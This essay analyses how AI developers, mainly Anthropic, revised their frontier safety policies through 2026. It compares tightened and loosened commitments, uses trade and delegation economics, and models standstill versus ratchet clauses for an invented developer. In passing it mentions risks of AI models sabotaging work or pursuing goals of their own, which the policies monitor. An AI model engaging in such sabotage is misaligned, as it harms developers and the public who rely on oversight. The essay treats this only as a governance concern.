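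The last row shows the main thing Anthropic kept. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its internal channel for reporting breaches and its yearly outside check on procedure. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. This is compatible with Zhu's count, which covers promises, not practice. The loosening mostly affected Anthropic's bound level for future models.

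Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old promises. The roadmap is a public list of goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it can't meet them. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal, which the company set and assessed itself, as completed on 6 October 2026.

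The other new element is a regular Risk Report, which describes the safeguards on all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks it can go ahead. If its practice later departs from the description, the company must track and report noteworthy changes. Like a transparency list in RCEP, a Risk Report discloses current practice but doesn't commit the company to maintaining it.

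Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Anthropic said its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Some of the future safeguards also looked out of reach for a company acting alone. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy.

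### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the commitment to pause as binding. Some accused Anthropic of going back on it, or of having made it sound firmer than it was.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the first version of its policy had a footnote letting the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and that the second version widened this exception. The policy also allowed for revisions from the start. Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but later changed their minds. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they would rather a company admit this than leave a promise in its policy that it won't keep. They also point out that a promise to pause gives a company a reason to deny that it has reached a threshold.

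That pressure may have been strong in the weeks before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold, leaving one that was much higher. It may have done so to escape an obligation that was about to take effect, or because it could no longer apply the test. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which counts somewhat in its favour.

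The footnote is a weaker defence than it looks, because it allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards under certain conditions, and Anthropic never claimed that those conditions had been met. Its main worry in version 3.0 was that a careful developer would pause while others rushed ahead, but it wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise in advance, though it could have kept it and used the exception if needed. Williams and Freund note that keeping the promise with its exception would have tempted the company to argue that going ahead added little risk even when it added a lot.

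The charge that Anthropic let people overestimate its promise is much stronger than the charge that it broke its own rules, since the rules allowed it to rewrite them. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the reasons for the change, agree that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thinks it better to break them openly now than silently later.

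Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Revisions since then have been mixed. Meta's April 2026 revision dropped its flat rule against releasing high-risk models but added 57 commitments. Google DeepMind made 16 changes to its existing commitments that month, 6 of which loosened them. In June, xAI made 34 such changes, 24 of which loosened its commitments. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's example influenced any of these revisions.

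### From version 3.0 to December 2026

Anthropic has made four more revisions, each with a redline. Version 3.1, in April 2026, specified that the threshold for automating AI research is a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, so doubling researchers' productivity alone would not meet it. The company called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. Zhu analyzed this revision separately and found that, of 61 commitments, four were weakened and one was new.

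In the same version, Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, whereas two and a half years earlier it had committed to pausing.

Version 3.2 tightened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's oversight body, request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", a phrase that could describe either a tightening or a loosening. In July, version 3.4 again changed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

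On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

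In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants the industry to slow down. The episode suggests that a company can drop a promise to pause and still be willing to pause. It is also a clear case of binding overhang, since Anthropic can return to its earlier pace without breaking any commitment.

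### What a one-way rule would have stopped

A rule that barred each of these companies from ever loosening any commitment in its policy would have blocked up to 230 of the 306 changes that Zhu traced, or about three quarters. It might have allowed a few of those 230, such as the eight relocations, if the new document was as binding as the old one. The companies could still have added the 173 new commitments, but they might not have wanted to. A company that knows it can never take back a promise has good reason to promise less, so the first versions of the policies would probably have been shorter or vaguer.

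Some of the changes that a strict rule would have blocked look like retreats. OpenAI dropped its promise of access for outside researchers and governments, and it is hard to see what mistake this corrected. Other changes look more like corrections, such as Anthropic's change to its sixfold buffer. The buffer required a prediction that Anthropic could not make from its tests, and a strict rule would have kept the requirement in force without making it any more achievable.

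Many changes fall in between. Google DeepMind may have removed "2x" from its threshold because nobody could measure it, but the threshold is now even harder to check. Meta's new rule lets it release models that the old rule would have kept back, but only with strong evidence that the safeguards work. Zhu's method correctly records both changes as weakenings, but that does not settle whether either was a good idea.

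Distinguishing retreats from corrections requires knowing the company's reason for each change. For 173 of the 230 changes, the company either published no account of the revision or published one that did not clearly identify the change.

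## Writing a schedule and telling tightening from loosening

Applying a one-way clause requires comparing the old text with the new and deciding which demands more of the company. The company's reasons for the change matter later, if it asks for an exception. Frontier safety policies are hard to compare because they mix promises with explanation, and one sentence can contain several promises that change independently. A schedule lists the promises the company will be held to and defines what would count as demanding more for each.

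### Choosing the unit

The drafter first has to decide what to compare: single promises, whole sections, or the total risk before and after the change.

Zhu compared single promises. A sentence counted as a commitment if the company was its subject and it had a verb such as "will", "aim" or "may", or described a standing practice. Conditional promises counted too, but descriptions of risks and reports of past tests did not. A clause that applies to each promise separately stops every retreat that someone notices, but it also stops a developer from swapping a weak precaution for a stronger one elsewhere.

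Comparing sections lets a company swap one commitment for another within a subject, but gains can then hide small losses. Zhu found that companies' accounts left 64% of individual changes unclear but only 49% of changed sections, because a section passed if the company had clearly disclosed any one change in it.

Total risk is the most permissive unit, and Anthropic already uses a mild version of it. Anthropic says that if its practice departs from its last Risk Report, it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes "do not significantly increase the level of risk". This unit has some appeal because risk is what people ultimately care about. But the developer makes the estimate, so a company that wanted to drop a precaution would only have to persuade itself that the precaution did little.

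Single promises are the better default because an outsider can check them against the text. Useful swaps can go through a correction procedure, in which someone other than the developer reviews them first.

### Six ways a promise can change

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters any of six things. The loosenings below come from Zhu's coding and Anthropic's changelog.

| Dimension | Tighter means | A real loosening |
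|---|---|---|
| Scope | The promise covers more models, risks or attackers | OpenAI said that models derived from one below its High threshold would ordinarily need no extra safeguards |
| Threshold or trigger | The duty arises earlier | xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty in a named test with a general standard of acceptable risk |
| Actor | Outsiders take part | xAI replaced its promise that outsiders would test its safeguards |
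| Obligation strength | The verb is firmer | A safety case that "will be updated" became one that "may be updated" |
| Disclosure | More people see more | Anthropic now has to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |
| Consequence | A test result obliges the developer to do more | Anthropic decided that signs of a model replicating on its own would prompt more tests, not automatically stricter safeguards |

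Zhu ranks obligation strength on a four-step scale. "Must", "will" and statements of current practice are at the top, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Zhu rejected the simpler method of judging every edit by its verb because most of the material changes altered something else, such as the scope or the consequence.

A drafter should also adopt a rule for lists before the first dispute. Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as part of the promise, so deleting an item is a material change. A list introduced by "for example" only illustrates the promise, so the company can change it freely.

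The six dimensions show where to look, but it can still be hard to tell whether a reworded threshold is tighter or looser. It helps to compare the set of models covered by the old wording, O, with the set covered by the new wording, N. The change tightens the policy if N contains all of O and more, and loosens it if O contains all of N and more. If each set contains a model that the other lacks, the change is mixed. If the wording is too vague for anyone to say which models belong in the sets, the direction is undecidable.

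### A schedule for an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to bind five promises.

| Entry | Bound level | Tighter means | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological threshold | Misuse filters must be running once novices with the model score 20 points higher on a named laboratory-planning test than novices with only web search | A smaller gap | Access for vetted biosecurity laboratories |
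| 2. Weight security | Security must keep out criminal groups and any single employee | More kinds of attacker | Attackers backed by a state |
| 3. Outside testing | Two groups with no financial stake in Larkfield must each test a model for 20 working days before release | More groups or more days, with neither falling | Models used only inside the company |
| 4. Holding back | Larkfield must not release a model that meets entry 1 until the filters and the security in entry 2 work | A halt to internal use or training as well | None |
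| 5. Risk report | Larkfield must publish a report on its models' severe risks every six months | More frequent reports or fewer redactions | Details that would help an attacker |

All five entries say "must", so any softer verb is a loosening. Most other changes have to be checked against the third column. Suppose Larkfield proposes to replace its two outside groups with three, each testing for 10 days. The number of groups rises, but the time each one gets falls, and the total drops from 40 days to 30. Without the words "with neither falling", Larkfield could present this as a tightening.

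The reservations deserve as much attention as the promises. The reservation for state-backed attackers is defensible, since Larkfield probably couldn't keep such a promise. The reservation for internal models is more worrying because, as Williams and Freund point out, models can be dangerous before public release, and Larkfield could use a model internally for a year without any outsider testing it.

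A schedule should also contain the full text of each promise, with no references to documents that the developer can edit separately. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic moved its promises on security audits into a separate compliance document. It had previously promised, among other things, periodic tests by renowned outside experts. The new text describes the company's controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed", which is much less specific. Anthropic has since withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document, so outsiders can't check what changed between them. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies had replaced a policy file with altered text under the same label or address. Larkfield could guard against this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the schedule, which would change if anyone altered even one character.

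### Four real edits

| Edit | What moved | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, May 2025 | Scope | Loosening |
| Anthropic merges two AI research thresholds, February 2026 | Threshold and consequence | Loosening |
| Anthropic rewords its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, May 2026 | Threshold | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind drops "2x" from its AI research threshold | Threshold | Undecidable for the number, but another deleted word loosens it |

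The insider edit is the simplest, because it only reduced the kinds of attacker that Anthropic's standard covered. Anthropic gives respectable reasons for the edit in its changelog. Its main worry about weapons was that many people would get unguarded access to a model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by one of a few capable employees. Its worry about AI research was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

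If Anthropic was right, the total risk hardly changed, and a clause based on total risk would have allowed the edit. A clause based on individual promises would have blocked it until Anthropic had made its case through a correction procedure. That delay seems reasonable, since the argument is short and an outside expert could assess it.

The merger removed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, so a model that could replace an entry-level researcher without doubling the pace of progress met a threshold before the merger but none after it. Anthropic also dropped the duty attached to the lower threshold, which was to make an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable. It now only recommends that the industry make a similar argument, at the higher threshold. The merger looks at first like tidying up because, as Williams and Freund explain, the single new threshold is how Anthropic had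 already defined the higher of the two old ones in practice.

Anthropic's best defence is that the same rewrite added a category for models that could carry out high-stakes sabotage. The company promises to describe those models' capabilities and tendencies, along with its monitoring, in its Risk Reports. If this entry replaces the affirmative case, the trigger may come earlier, but the duty is lighter, because describing a risk is easier than showing that it is acceptable. The change would then be mixed. Under Zhu's rule, a mixed change counts as a weakening, so a clause that followed the rule would block the merger on either reading.

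The edit to the chemical and biological threshold is harder to classify as tightening or loosening. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, it has been a model that can stand in for scarce human expertise, allowing a well-resourced team to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon now only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19.

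A model that gives a team significant help with an extremely destructive weapon but can't replace the specialist meets only the old threshold. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, meets only the new one. The change therefore loosens the threshold in one respect and tightens it in another. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic called the change a clarification and not a substantive revision. The new threshold may well be better, since "significantly help" is vague, but it covers a different set of models.

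A drafter could avoid choosing between the two wordings by keeping both and applying the safeguards to any model that meets either. Every model the old wording covered stays covered, so adding a new wording this way can never loosen the policy. But old thresholds pile up, including ones nobody can measure, and the developer would need a correction procedure to remove them.

A reader can easily focus on the wrong words in Google DeepMind's edit. The company dropped the "2x" and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates", but it also changed the description of the model from one that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development to one that "has been used" to do so.

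The effect of removing the number is unclear. "Substantially" could now mean 1.5 times or 3 times. "Historical rates" might include the slower progress of earlier decades, which would make the threshold easier to meet, or the faster progress since 2024, which would make it harder. Under Zhu's rule, a company can drop an example introduced by "e.g." without changing the promise, but Zhu still coded this edit as a weakening because the threshold no longer included a number.

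The missing "can" is a better reason for that verdict. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody has yet used to do so, would have met the old threshold but doesn't meet the new one. Safeguards are most useful before the developer starts using the model that way.

### The same number from a different baseline

A commitment can loosen even though its number stays the same, as Brazil's climate pledge did. Brazil's first pledge under the Paris Agreement gave an indicative figure for 2030 of 43% below its 2005 emissions, which it then put at about 2.1 billion tonnes. That allowed about 1.2 billion tonnes in 2030. Its December 2020 pledge kept the 43% but used a newer estimate of 2.8 billion tonnes for 2005, which raised the permitted emissions by a third, to about 1.6 billion tonnes.

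Better data is a good reason to revise an estimate, but Brazil would have needed a 57% cut from the new baseline to stay at 1.2 billion tonnes. The 2020 pledge also turned the indicative figure into a firm target, so the commitment became firmer but allowed more emissions. In 2023 Brazil returned to 1.2 billion tonnes, which by then meant a 53% cut because the estimate for 2005 had changed again. The loosening in 2020 would have breached a clause that bound the tonnes, but not one that bound only the percentage.

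Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has had three baselines in 2026, although the required speed-up has always been a doubling.

| Version | Progress has to run at twice |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | The rate of 2018–2024 |
| 3.1, April | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July | That expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help |

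The first change is undecidable, since nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. The second is a loosening, because progress now has to beat two baselines instead of one. Any case that meets the July test would also have met the April one, but not the reverse. Anthropic changed another condition from a trend that "could lead" to even greater acceleration to one that "seems likely to lead" to it.

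The company explains that it did not want to count cases where overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This describes the removed cases fairly, and the company may be right that they are less alarming, but removing them loosens the threshold.

Small changes to this baseline have a large effect on the threshold because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If the baseline were 12 instead of 9, a third higher, the threshold would be 144, more than three quarters higher.

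*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had already met even this looser threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]", so an expected doubling was enough. Had the company deleted "expect", much as Google DeepMind deleted "can", it could have waited for the doubling to happen.

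Larkfield's first entry has a baseline problem too. It compares novices who have the model with novices who have only web search. As search engines add better AI answers, the second group will do better, the gap will shrink, and Larkfield could release a more dangerous model without meeting the threshold. Anthropic's reworded weapons threshold avoids this by comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Larkfield should likewise limit its comparison group to the tools available on a set date.

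### When the test changes

A developer can also keep a threshold but change the test for it. A weaker test finds fewer dangerous models, which has much the same effect as a higher threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It also replaced a rule to use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities with a promise to match the effort it expected from real adversaries.

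But freezing the tests would be a mistake. Anthropic argues that fixed tests can miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. It replaced some placeholder autonomy tests before updating its policy, believing the new ones were better.

Larkfield could let a new test replace the old one after running both on the same models for a period, provided the new test flags every model that the old one flags. This rule would preserve some false alarms, and a new test might match the old one on today's models but fail to flag more capable ones later. But it would stop a developer from switching to an easier test just as a model began to fail the old one.

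### Trades between entries

Developers often loosen one promise and tighten another in the same revision. In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its requirement to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but promised to disclose publicly, at a high level, when it redacts the public report.

Anthropic notes that its previous report already met the standard, so the new promise required nothing new of it at the time. The promise still has some value because it prevents a later retreat. But under a clause based on comparing whole sections, a developer could offset real loosenings by promising things it already does. It could even hold back easy promises to trade later.

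The February rewrite was a much larger trade. Williams and Freund think the new Risk Reports and roadmap help make up for the promises Anthropic dropped, and they may be right. But a public report and a promise to pause training have no common unit. Comparing tonnes could settle whether Brazil's new pledge allowed more emissions, but two experts could disagree indefinitely about Anthropic's exchange. Larkfield's schedule should therefore treat each entry separately and leave any trade to the correction procedure, where the developer would have to say which half of the exchange changes what the developer does.

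### Risks that nobody has listed

All five of Larkfield's entries are bound items, as on a positive list in trade. If a new danger appears, such as a model that is unusually good at manipulating people, only the six-monthly report covers it. A list of exceptions would instead bind Larkfield on every severe risk except those it reserved.

The lists of risks change quickly. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite added sabotage and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing although they were never a formal category. The rewrite came less than six months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. Zhu found that it also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and that Anthropic's account of the rewrite didn't mention this. Keeping that list was an easy way to notice risks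 before anyone knew where to set a threshold.

An exceptions list would have covered cyber risk unless Anthropic had openly reserved it. But it's unclear what the list would oblige a developer to do, since AI safety has no general rule like equal treatment in trade. The nearest thing is Anthropic's recommendation that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. A duty that vague can cover every risk, but nobody could tell whether a revision had tightened it.

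Developers would also protect themselves with broad reservations. If an exceptions list excluded "risks not yet understood at signature", it would work like a list of bound items, because it would cover only the risks already understood. Governments do reserve whole subjects, as in Annex II of the Trans-Pacific agreement.

The two kinds of list suit different duties. Thresholds and safeguards need detail, so Larkfield should bind them item by item. The duty to look for and report risks needs much less detail, and could cover everything Larkfield has not expressly reserved. Larkfield could then promise that any risk appearing in two consecutive reports will get either its own entry in the schedule or a published reservation with reasons. Under that rule, a new risk could go without a threshold for about a year, but after that Larkfield could not leave it out of the schedule without saying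 so.

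## Choosing between a standstill and a ratchet

Once a developer such as the invented Larkfield has settled what counts as tighter for each promise, it has to decide whether each floor stays fixed (a standstill) or rises whenever the developer tightens its practice (a ratchet). A ratchet locks in even the tightening that the developer meant as an experiment, so the developer may offer less under a ratchet, even though a ratchet looks safer than a standstill.

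### The case for a simple floor

Economists study a closely related choice, which they call the delegation problem. One person hands a decision to another, who knows more about it but wants something slightly different. The first person cannot pay the second to choose well, and so can only rule out some of the options.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) applied this to saving. A person making a plan knows they will later learn something useful, such as how badly they need the money, but will also be tempted to overspend. Removing all choice prevents overspending but also keeps them from acting on what they learn. The best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, and under certain conditions it consists only of that minimum, leaving the person free to save more.

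Amador and colleagues show that if the rule let people with the greatest need to spend more than everyone else, they would spend more than the planner would want for *any* level of need. Flexibility for them therefore has no value, and nothing is lost by putting a flat limit on their spending. People with weaker needs save more than the minimum anyway, so the rule doesn't affect them.

This carries over to AI fairly well. A developer knows more about its models than outsiders do, and it has commercial reasons to want weaker safeguards than the public would choose. If it asks for the weakest safeguards allowed, it may have good evidence that they are enough, but it might have made the same request without any. If it adds a safeguard at its own expense, it probably has evidence that the safeguard is needed. The rule should treat these choices differently, and a floor does so by limiting how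 far the developer can weaken safeguards while leaving it free to add them.

*The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) extended the argument to trade. In its model, two governments agree on which tariffs to permit. The importing government later learns privately how hard its industries are pressing for protection, and picks one of the permitted tariffs. In one broad case, a simple cap is the best agreement if strong pressure is at least as likely as weak pressure and if the importer's welfare curve bends no more than twice as sharply as the joint one.

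A government under little pressure then charges less than the cap, so a well-designed cap should produce some binding overhang. Closing the gap completely would leave the better-informed party no room to use what it knows. But the gap can still be too wide. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate that world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to their ceilings.

If the parties can pay each other efficiently enough, however, they can do better than a cap. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected two of the original results on saving by showing that the best rule can include deliberate waste. For a developer, that might mean having to complete a slow and expensive procedure before using a laxer option.

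Under a ratchet, unlike a standstill, the limit depends on what the party did before. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) studies whether it should, using a model of a government that is tempted to overspend. If each year's needs are unrelated to the last, the best limit ignores past needs. If needs persist from year to year, the best long-term rule becomes too lax after high spending and strict again after low spending, because the prospect of losing discipline later discourages overspending now.

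The right level of an AI safeguard surely persists from year to year, so the rule for setting it should probably depend on history. But the rule that Halac and Yared derive can loosen as well as tighten, and a ratchet can only tighten. They also find that if a government can reset its limit before each period, the best limit depends only on its current debt and the latest shock. The equivalent for a developer would be a standstill whose floor comes up for renewal on fixed dates, in light of the latest evidence.

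### When extra effort raises the bar

The main problem with ratchets is that they can discourage good performance, as planners in command economies found long ago. If a factory beat its target this year, planners raised next year's target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this practice almost universal in economic planning and modelled the factory's response. The manager has to weigh a larger reward now against harder targets later, and may hold back, which economists call the *ratchet effect*.

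The ratchet effect is worst when the people setting the target can't see what the factory is capable of. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the fact that a firm usually knows more about its production possibilities than the planner does. When the firm performs well, it reveals that knowledge to the planner.

In the experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) also observed substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost none once they introduced it. This is not evidence that competition between AI developers would have the same effect, because they compete mostly over capability and price.

 

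Field evidence is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests used in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

A ratchet clause creates the same incentive without a planner, because its text turns each improvement into a duty. How a developer holds back depends on what the clause covers. If it covers practice, Larkfield has a reason not to try a new safeguard at all. If it covers only what Larkfield writes into its schedule, Larkfield can run the safeguard and leave it out of the schedule. The public then gets the safeguard's protection without a commitment to keep it, which is much better than Larkfield never trying it.

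### Credit for moving first

Trade negotiators face a similar problem. A government that cuts a tariff on its own gives up something it could have traded for a cut abroad, so it may delay the cut until the next round of talks. The usual remedy is to give credit for voluntary liberalisation, which means negotiating as if the cut had not happened.

Suppose a country has promised a tariff of at most 20%, cuts it voluntarily to 16%, and then joins a trade round in which everyone cuts by 30%. If the country gets credit for its voluntary cut, the 30% cut starts from 20% and its tariff ends at 14%. Otherwise, the cut starts from 16% and the tariff ends at 11.2%.

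Mattoo and Olarreaga (2001), in *Should Credit be Given for Autonomous Liberalization in Multilateral Trade Negotiations?*, argue that the timing of the promise of credit matters most. If governments agree on credit at the start of a new round, they only reward countries for cuts already made, and the countries that made none will resist. If they agree on it at the end of the previous round, the prospect of credit can prompt cuts that would not otherwise happen.

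A drawback of this remedy is that a country with credit for acting early cuts less in the negotiating round itself. In the Uruguay Round, several countries that had recently opened their farm trade negotiated a baseline from before those reforms, and in many areas actual protection hardly changed. Someone also has to enforce the credit, because once a country has acted early, the others gain by refusing to honor it.

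The rules for trade in services require each round to settle how to treat voluntary steps, but they leave the details until later. According to IISD's *Trade in Services*, members were supposed to agree on the details before bargaining over market access began, but had not done so when the first requests went out. The later texts, collected in the Commonwealth's *Doha Development Round Documents Calling for Special and Differential Treatment*, include a promise to the poorest countries of "appropriate credit", a term that could mean almost anything. Mattoo and Olarreaga point out that services markets nevertheless opened substantially after the Uruguay Round, while agriculture, with no clear promise of credit, opened very little. The two sectors differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence that promising credit encourages countries to open their markets.

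A ratchet makes credit more important. Without one, a country that has cut its tariff can still ask for something in return for binding the cut, because its partners would make concessions to rule out a reversal. A ratchet binds the cut automatically, so the country loses that leverage as well.

For AI developers, credit would have to come from a later law or industry agreement. Suppose Larkfield raises its outside testing from 20 working days to 30, and a year later an agreement requires every member to increase its testing time by 50%. Without credit, Larkfield would have to test for 45 days. If the agreement measured the increase from a date before Larkfield made its change, Larkfield would only have to continue testing for 30 days. For this credit to influence Larkfield's decision, someone with the power to ensure that date was used would have to announce it beforehand.

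### A model with two possible answers

A simple example shows how these incentives trade off. Suppose an AI model needs either 1 or 3 weeks of outside testing before release, with equal probability. Larkfield has to choose a level for the first period without knowing which is right. Everyone then learns the right level, and new managers set the level for the second period. They want a level *b* weeks below the right one, so if the right level is 3 and *b* is 0.5, they want 2.5.

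The loss in each period is the square of the distance from the right level. The first managers have no bias, and they choose the opening level that minimises the total expected loss over both periods.

With free revision, they open at 2, which is wrong by 1 either way and gives a loss of 1. The new managers then miss by *b*, which adds *b*², so the total loss is 1 + *b*².

A standstill with a floor of 1 still lets Larkfield open at 2, because its practice doesn't move the floor. If the right level turns out to be 1, the floor stops the new managers from going lower, and the second period adds nothing to the total. If it is 3, they go down to 3 − *b*, and the floor is too low to stop them. The total is 1 + *b*²/2, for *b* up to 2.

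Under a ratchet, the opening level *x* becomes the floor. If the right level is 1, Larkfield is stuck with *x* in both periods. If it is 3 and the bias is small, the new managers choose 3 − *b*, which is above the floor. The expected total is

(*x* − 1)² + ½(3 − *x*)² + ½*b*².

The first term has no ½ because that error happens twice. The total is lowest at *x* = 5/3, or about 1.67, where it equals 4/3 + *b*²/2. The ratchet makes the first managers open lower even though they care only about getting the level right, because a level that is too high will last longer than one that is too low.

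This changes when *b* passes about 1.15. The new managers would then fall back to the floor whatever the right level is, so the opening level has to serve for both periods. The best opening level is again 2, at a cost of 1 per period.

| Rule | Opening level | Total expected loss | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free revision | 2 | 1 + *b*² | 1.25 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Standstill at 1 | 2 | 1 + *b*²/2, for *b* up to 2 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 2.13 |
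| Ratchet | 1.67, then 2 | 4/3 + *b*²/2 up to about 1.15, then 2 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 2.00 |

The standstill is better than free revision for any bias. The ratchet is better than free revision once *b* exceeds 0.82, and better than the standstill once *b* exceeds 1.41. The two possible answers are 2 weeks apart, so the ratchet is the better clause only when the later managers' bias exceeds about seven tenths of that gap.

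### What would change the ranking

The model assumes that being too lax is as bad as being too strict. If being too lax is three times as bad, the ratchet starts to outperform the standstill at a bias of 1 instead of 1.41. The model also assumes even odds. If there is an 80% chance that the right level is 3, the point at which the ratchet becomes better falls to about 0.89. So the ratchet suits dangers that are probably serious and whose consequences are hard to undo.

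The ratchet wins at high bias, but a drafter who expected such biased successors could match it by writing a standstill with a floor of 2, which also gives a total of 2. With only two periods, a ratchet is a standstill whose floor has to equal the opening level, so it can never beat a standstill with the best possible floor.

A ratchet is worth having when a developer reaches a good level later, after learning something nobody could have written into the schedule when it was signed. Suppose the careful managers stay for a second period, now knowing the right level, and the biased ones arrive in a third.

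| Rule over three periods | Total expected loss |
|---|---|
| Free revision | 1 + *b*² |
| Standstill at 1 | 1 + *b*²/2, for *b* up to 2 |
| Ratchet from the start | 1.5 |
| Ratchet from the end of the second period | 1 |

No rule can do better than 1, because nobody knows the right level in the first period. The delayed ratchet achieves 1 by letting the careful managers correct their opening guess and then locking in the correction. But if the biased managers arrive a period earlier, a delayed ratchet can only lock in their choice. Even with a standstill at 1 in the meantime, it does no better than that standstill alone.

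The most doubtful assumption is that the first managers are unbiased. Suppose they too want a level that is *b* too low, and choose the opening level accordingly. A ratchet then makes them open at 1.67 − *b* instead of 2 − *b*. The total loss is 4/3 + 2*b*², compared with 1 + 2*b*² under free revision, so the ratchet does worse whatever the size of the bias. A ratchet protects a careful company from later managers, but it doesn't make a careless company more careful, and it gives that company another reason to start low. A standstill at 1 would still help, but someone other than the managers would probably have to insist on it.

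Having only two possible answers also matters. Amador and Bagwell note that a cap is not the best agreement when there are only two possible levels of political pressure. Here, Larkfield could permit only exactly 1 week or exactly 3 weeks of testing. If the right level were 3 and *b* were below 1, the new managers would choose 3, since 1 is even further from what they want. The total loss would be 1. This depends on knowing both candidates in advance. With many possible answers, the gaps between permitted levels would rule out some that might be right.

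Finally, everyone in the model learns the right level without effort or expense, whereas in practice the developer does much of the assessing and has a stake in the result.

### A less ambitious first policy

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies and later led the work on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he always saw the original policy as a first version to improve on. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable.

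This is close to what the model predicts. Public resistance to loosening works like an informal ratchet, and people who expect it make weaker initial commitments, even if they only want to avoid being stuck with a mistake. But this account is one person's hindsight, given while defending a loosening he led, so it can't show how much less Anthropic would have promised had it expected that resistance.

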